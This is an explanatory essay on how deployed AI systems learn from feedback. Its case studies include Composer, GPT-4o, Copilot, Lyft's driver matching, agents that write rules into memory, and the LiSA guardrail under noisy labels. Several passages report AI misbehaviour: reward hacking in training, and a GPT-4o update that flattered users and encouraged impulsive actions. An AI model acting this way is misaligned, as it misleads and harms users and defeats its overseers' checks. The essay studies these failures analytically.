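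Jackson and colleagues consider reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what its designers wanted, a bigger risk in live training than in simulation. But they argue that it is also harder to hide in live training, because real users notice when their work doesn't get done, while a simulator records a higher score. Simulated training is also vulnerable. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) reports the company's warning that heavier training on synthetic tasks had made reward hacking more of a problem in Composer 2.5.

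The argument that users will expose a hack holds only if they notice the problem and their reactions reveal it, but users sometimes like the behavior that causes the harm.

### When users approve of the wrong behavior

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because it had made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

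OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT‑4o update that combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check, and that the ratings probably made the shift worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

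The tests required for release missed the problem because none of them measured flattery. Automated tests of behavior generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, and later called that the wrong decision.

A larger A/B test would not have helped, because the test partly measured whether users approved of the answers, as the new reward did. A model that had learned to win approval would likely pass. Similarly, the delivery robot that counted an empty tray as a delivery would pass a test that counted empty trays. A release test can catch a bad reward only if it uses a different measure, such as the testers' judgment in this case.

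The release finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. The company has since said that behavior problems can block a release even when the A/B results are good.

GitHub had a milder form of the problem with its coding assistant, Copilot. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company first optimized Copilot for acceptance rate, then realized that this could favor large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It began to optimize other measures too, including how many of the accepted characters stayed in the code. The new model scored 20% higher on that measure and 12% higher on acceptance rate.

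### Learning where drivers are worth most

Fares are less ambiguous feedback than thumbs-up ratings. The ride-hailing company Lyft used fares to train the system that matches drivers with riders. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes how the system worked and how Lyft tested it.

Sending each rider the nearest driver can make pickups take longer overall. Suppose driver B is two minutes from a rider and driver A is three minutes away. A minute later, another rider asks for a car, five minutes from B and ten from A. If B has already gone to the first rider, the two pickups take 12 minutes in total. If the company waits and assigns both at once, A takes the first rider, B takes the second, and the total is 8 minutes. Lyft therefore collects requests for a few seconds, scores every possible pair of driver and rider, and chooses the set of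 matches with the highest total score.

The scores also have to account for where a trip leaves the driver. Lyft's system estimates V(s), the amount an available driver in situation s, such as Oakland at 7 a.m., can expect to earn over the following hours. The value of a trip, ignoring cancellations and the discount for later earnings, is

fare + V(destination) − V(current place)

Suppose V is $225 in Oakland and $210 in San Francisco. A $45 trip from Oakland to San Francisco is worth $30 to the driver. A $30 trip from Oakland to a suburb where V is $150 is worth −$45, because the driver will struggle to find another rider there.

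After each match, the system moves its estimate of the starting place's value a fraction of the way toward the fare plus the destination's value. This is the delivery robot's update rule with the destination's value added to the reward. With a step size of 0.1, the trip to San Francisco raises Oakland's value by $3. For every few seconds a driver waits without a rider, the system slightly lowers the value of the driver's location.

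This design limits some of the errors described earlier. The update uses the value of the driver's actual destination rather than the highest value among all possible destinations, so it avoids one source of the maximization bias in Q-learning. The matching step can still favor an overrated area, but drivers sent there will wait, and the waiting lowers the estimate. An underrated area also keeps producing evidence because riders continue to request trips to and from it, whereas the robot gets no such evidence about a corridor it has stopped using.

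The values also change with demand. On New Year's Eve in Miami, when drivers were scarce, the estimates rose above the previous week's, then returned to similar levels several days later. A system that relearned its values once a week could have missed most of that period.

### Testing a system that affects everyone

Lyft tested its new matching method with a switchback experiment, which turns the method on and off for a whole region at a time. It couldn't use an A/B test because, if the new method spreads drivers more evenly across a city, riders matched by the old method benefit too, and the difference between the groups wouldn't measure the improvement.

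In a simplified version, the company divides the week into one-hour periods. It chooses at random whether to use the new method in the first hour, uses the other method in the second, and continues in pairs. The following week it reverses every choice, so over the two weeks each method runs once in every hour of the week. This prevents the mistake of the robot that used corridor A only by day and corridor B only by night.

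The effects took two or three hours to settle after each switch, so Lyft needed periods of more than four hours. A week has 168 one-hour periods but only 42 four-hour ones, so getting the same number of periods takes about four times as many weeks. The company also discarded data from around each switch. In 2021 it ran the experiment for a month across all its regions.

The new method reduced the share of requests for which Lyft could find no driver by 13% and rider cancellations by 3%, and it raised the share of rides with a five-star rating by 1%. Using internal models, Lyft estimated the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year, and it introduced the method everywhere that year. Azagirre and colleagues, most of whom worked at Lyft, report these results without margins of error. Still, the design is strong because the new method ran at randomly chosen times.

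The experiment tested the learning method as a whole. The values it learned changed every few seconds without being tested individually. Lyft could accept this partly because the learner adjusted only the estimates for places, times and types of vehicle, while the procedure that chose the matches stayed the same. The company rejected a neural network for the estimates because people could not inspect it well enough for such an important system.

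### Learning rules without changing the model

A language-model agent can also learn while its weights stay fixed, as in the banking experiment by Tablan and colleagues. In the main tests, Mistral Large wrote its rules either from verdicts alone or from verdicts plus correct solutions provided after failures.

Each agent attempted 97 customer requests four times, and no agent repeated a request until all the agents had attempted every request once. With or without a memory, each agent could always search about 700 policy documents, so the memory had to add something the documents didn't provide. In the first round, the agents with an empty memory did about as well as the agent without a memory. By the fourth round, the number of completed requests had risen from 9 to 23 for the agent that received solutions, and from 5 to 14 for the agent that received only verdicts.

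A correct solution gives much more information than a verdict. If only one of ten possible actions is right, a verdict of failure rules out one, while the correct solution rules out nine. Mistral Large without a memory never completed 84 of the requests. With correct solutions it completed 22 of those at least once, but with verdicts only 5. The verdicts mostly helped it repeat what had already worked. After a success, the agent that received verdicts succeeded again on the next attempt 88% of the time, compared with 65% for the agent that received correct solutions.

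A failure without a correction could teach the agent only what to avoid, because the agent knew that its approach had failed but had no evidence that any other would work. In the banking test, a program compared the final account records with the correct ones, so the verdict did not depend on luck.

In a noisy task, the same rule could create the hot stove effect. If the delivery robot writes "avoid corridor A" after one blocked trip, it draws a false lesson about the corridor, even though the trip did fail. An avoidance rule therefore needs to be based on several failures or retested occasionally.

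The agent also sometimes misapplied learned rules to requests that resembled earlier ones. Of the 13 requests that Mistral Large had completed at least once without a memory, it completed 11 with a memory of verdicts and 10 with a memory of solutions. Tablan and colleagues think losses of this size could be due to chance.

The rules were general enough for another model to use. Mistral Large succeeded on 28.9% of attempts with a fixed copy of the memory built by Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, which was better than with its own memory. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 24.8% to 31.4% with the rules from Mistral Large. Sharing a memory would spread false rules just as easily as useful ones.

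The experiment repeated the same requests, so it did not measure how well the rules help with new kinds of request. This adds to the limits mentioned earlier, such as error-free verdicts and single runs by the memory system's own makers.

### When some of the feedback is wrong

In *LiSA*, Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when some of the feedback is false. Their system improves a guardrail, a model that decides whether to allow or refuse an AI agent's action, without changing the guardrail's weights. At the end of each simulated day, the system receives reports of the guardrail's mistakes, and another model turns them into written rules. Broad rules cover many situations, but where similar cases call for different decisions, the system also writes narrower ones, such as a rule for sharing a client's insurance details with a coworker who doesn't need them.

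LiSA keeps count of the reports that support or contradict each broad rule, and uses the rule only when it has enough evidence. If s reports support a rule and c contradict it, the system describes the rule's unknown accuracy with the distribution

Beta(1 + s, 1 + c)

and takes a low percentile of it as the rule's score. At the 5th percentile, a rule with one supporting report scores 0.22, although it has been right every time. After ten supporting reports it scores 0.76, and one contradiction lowers that to 0.66. The guardrail ignores a rule whose score is below a set threshold. This is the same idea as pessimism in reinforcement learning, applied to written rules.

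Kim and colleagues then reversed a random 10% or 20% of the reported labels. The table shows the final F1 scores on cases not used for learning, averaged over three sets of privacy and safety tests. F1 falls when the guardrail wrongly allows or refuses an action, and a perfect score is 1.

| Method | No false labels | 10% false | 20% false |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
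| AGrail, which updates a checklist | 0.857 | 0.846 | 0.832 |
| Synapse, which stores single cases | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| ReasoningBank, which writes broad rules | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

When 20% of the labels were false, LiSA kept 69% of its improvement over the guardrail that didn't learn. ReasoningBank kept 33%, because one false report can become a rule that affects many later decisions. Synapse kept 62%, because a false case misleads it only in similar situations, but it gained less from correct feedback.

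The evidence threshold accounts for most of LiSA's resistance to noise. When 20% of labels were false, removing it lowered the score to 0.854, about the same as ReasoningBank's. Judging rules by their raw success rate gave 0.883, because a rule with one success then looks as reliable as a rule with many. With correct labels, the threshold made almost no difference to the average score (0.962 with it, 0.959 without). A company that tested only with correct labels might therefore conclude that the threshold was unnecessary.

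The noise in the simulation was milder than a company might face. The simulation reported only real mistakes, so a false label could mark a wrong decision as correct, but nobody complained about a correct one. Each label also had the same independent chance of being false. Real users may all object to the same correct but inconvenient refusal, and their reports would then add support for a bad rule until it passed the threshold. The GPT-4o update suggests that such shared preferences can be strong.

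### Gaining skills without losing old ones

A fixed model can't forget through weight changes, but an agent's memory can still make it perform worse. Hu, Long and Wang (2026) point out that an agent can read only a limited amount of text at once, so old and new experiences must share that space. An old lesson may still be stored but have no effect because the agent retrieves something else.

Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCL*, found that the order and choice of tasks strongly affect what a test of memory can show. They built sequences of coding, research and language-understanding tasks in which later tasks reuse parts of earlier solutions, evidence or procedures, and compared them with ordinary sequences, where such overlap isn't guaranteed. The designed sequences showed which memory systems were better at learning new things, but the ordinary ones hardly distinguished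 them. On ordinary sequences and on tasks held back from learning, memory often helped little and sometimes lowered performance.

An agent can therefore appear to learn well because its test is repetitive, as the banking test was by design. Shu and colleagues conclude that memory systems need to better balance absorbing new lessons with reliably reusing old ones.

*Continual Learning Bench* (2026) separately measures how well agents carry over old lessons and how fast they adapt. It gives agents a series of related tasks, such as database work or forecasting disease outbreaks, whose hidden structure changes from time to time. Improvement at the start of a new variant measures carryover, and improvement within a variant measures adaptation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a simple notepad did best at carrying lessons over but was slower to adapt. Agents often read too much into their latest observations.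 Dedicated memory systems did worse than keeping the past tasks in the model's context.

Storing lessons separately for each type of task can help. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) had an agent repair code over 12 rounds in which several families of tasks recurred. The agent tested each proposed skill by running code and retrieved it only for tasks of the same family. Across 27 random orders, its average score was 0.063 higher than with one shared memory and 0.055 higher than with a memory that never changed, so the shared memory was slightly worse than no learning. None of the 63 skills the agent accepted caused any observed harm, but by the rule for collision-free trips, up to about 5% of such skills could still be harmful.

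Many agents can't rerun a task to test a lesson, because the customer has gone or the records have changed. *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) proposes checking each stored claim against later tasks, and admitting or revising it as evidence accumulates. This also deals with claims that were once true but no longer are. For example, if a robot has noted that a corridor is blocked but still tries it, the note should lose support when the robot starts getting through again.

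### Weights or memory

The three kinds of system differ in how much experience they need before they change, and in what people can do about a mistake.

| | Composer: retrained weights | Lyft: updated values | Banking agent: written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience before a change | Billions of tokens | One match or a few seconds of waiting | One conversation |
| How people inspect it | Tests and monitoring of behavior | Maps of the values by place and time | Reading the rules |
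| How people undo a mistake | Restore an earlier version | Reset the values or turn off the learner | Delete the rule |

Written rules need the fewest trials, but a false rule can also take effect after a single conversation. An evidence threshold removes part of the advantage by requiring more trials. If the 5th percentile of a rule's estimated reliability had to reach 0.8, the rule would need 13 supporting reports and no contradictions.

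Retrained weights are the hardest to inspect. Cursor discovered the unnecessary questions by tracking how often Composer made edits, and nobody could have found them by reading the weights. Retraining also risks catastrophic forgetting, although *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) describes evidence that mixing in examples from earlier tasks can protect a language model's abilities. But a lesson stored in the weights doesn't take up space in the model's working text or depend on a successful search.

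Restoring old weights is simple if the company has kept them, but it removes everything the newer version learned. OpenAI had to withdraw the whole GPT-4o update, including the changes intended to improve memory and supply fresher data. Deleting a written rule is more precise but may not remove all of its effects. The memory system in the banking experiment can merge similar lessons and derive new ones from groups of them, so a false rule may remain in another form unless the system records where each rule came from.

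Written rules also suit fixed policies better than uncertain events. A bank's policy either applies to a customer or doesn't, so a "when this, then that" rule can be correct every time. The statement "corridor A is clear" is false on one trip in five, so with enough evidence its score would settle near 0.8. A threshold of 0.9 would then exclude it permanently, even though taking A is the best choice. The delivery robot's memory should instead hold counts of clear and blocked trips down each corridor, so that the robot can work out which one to take.
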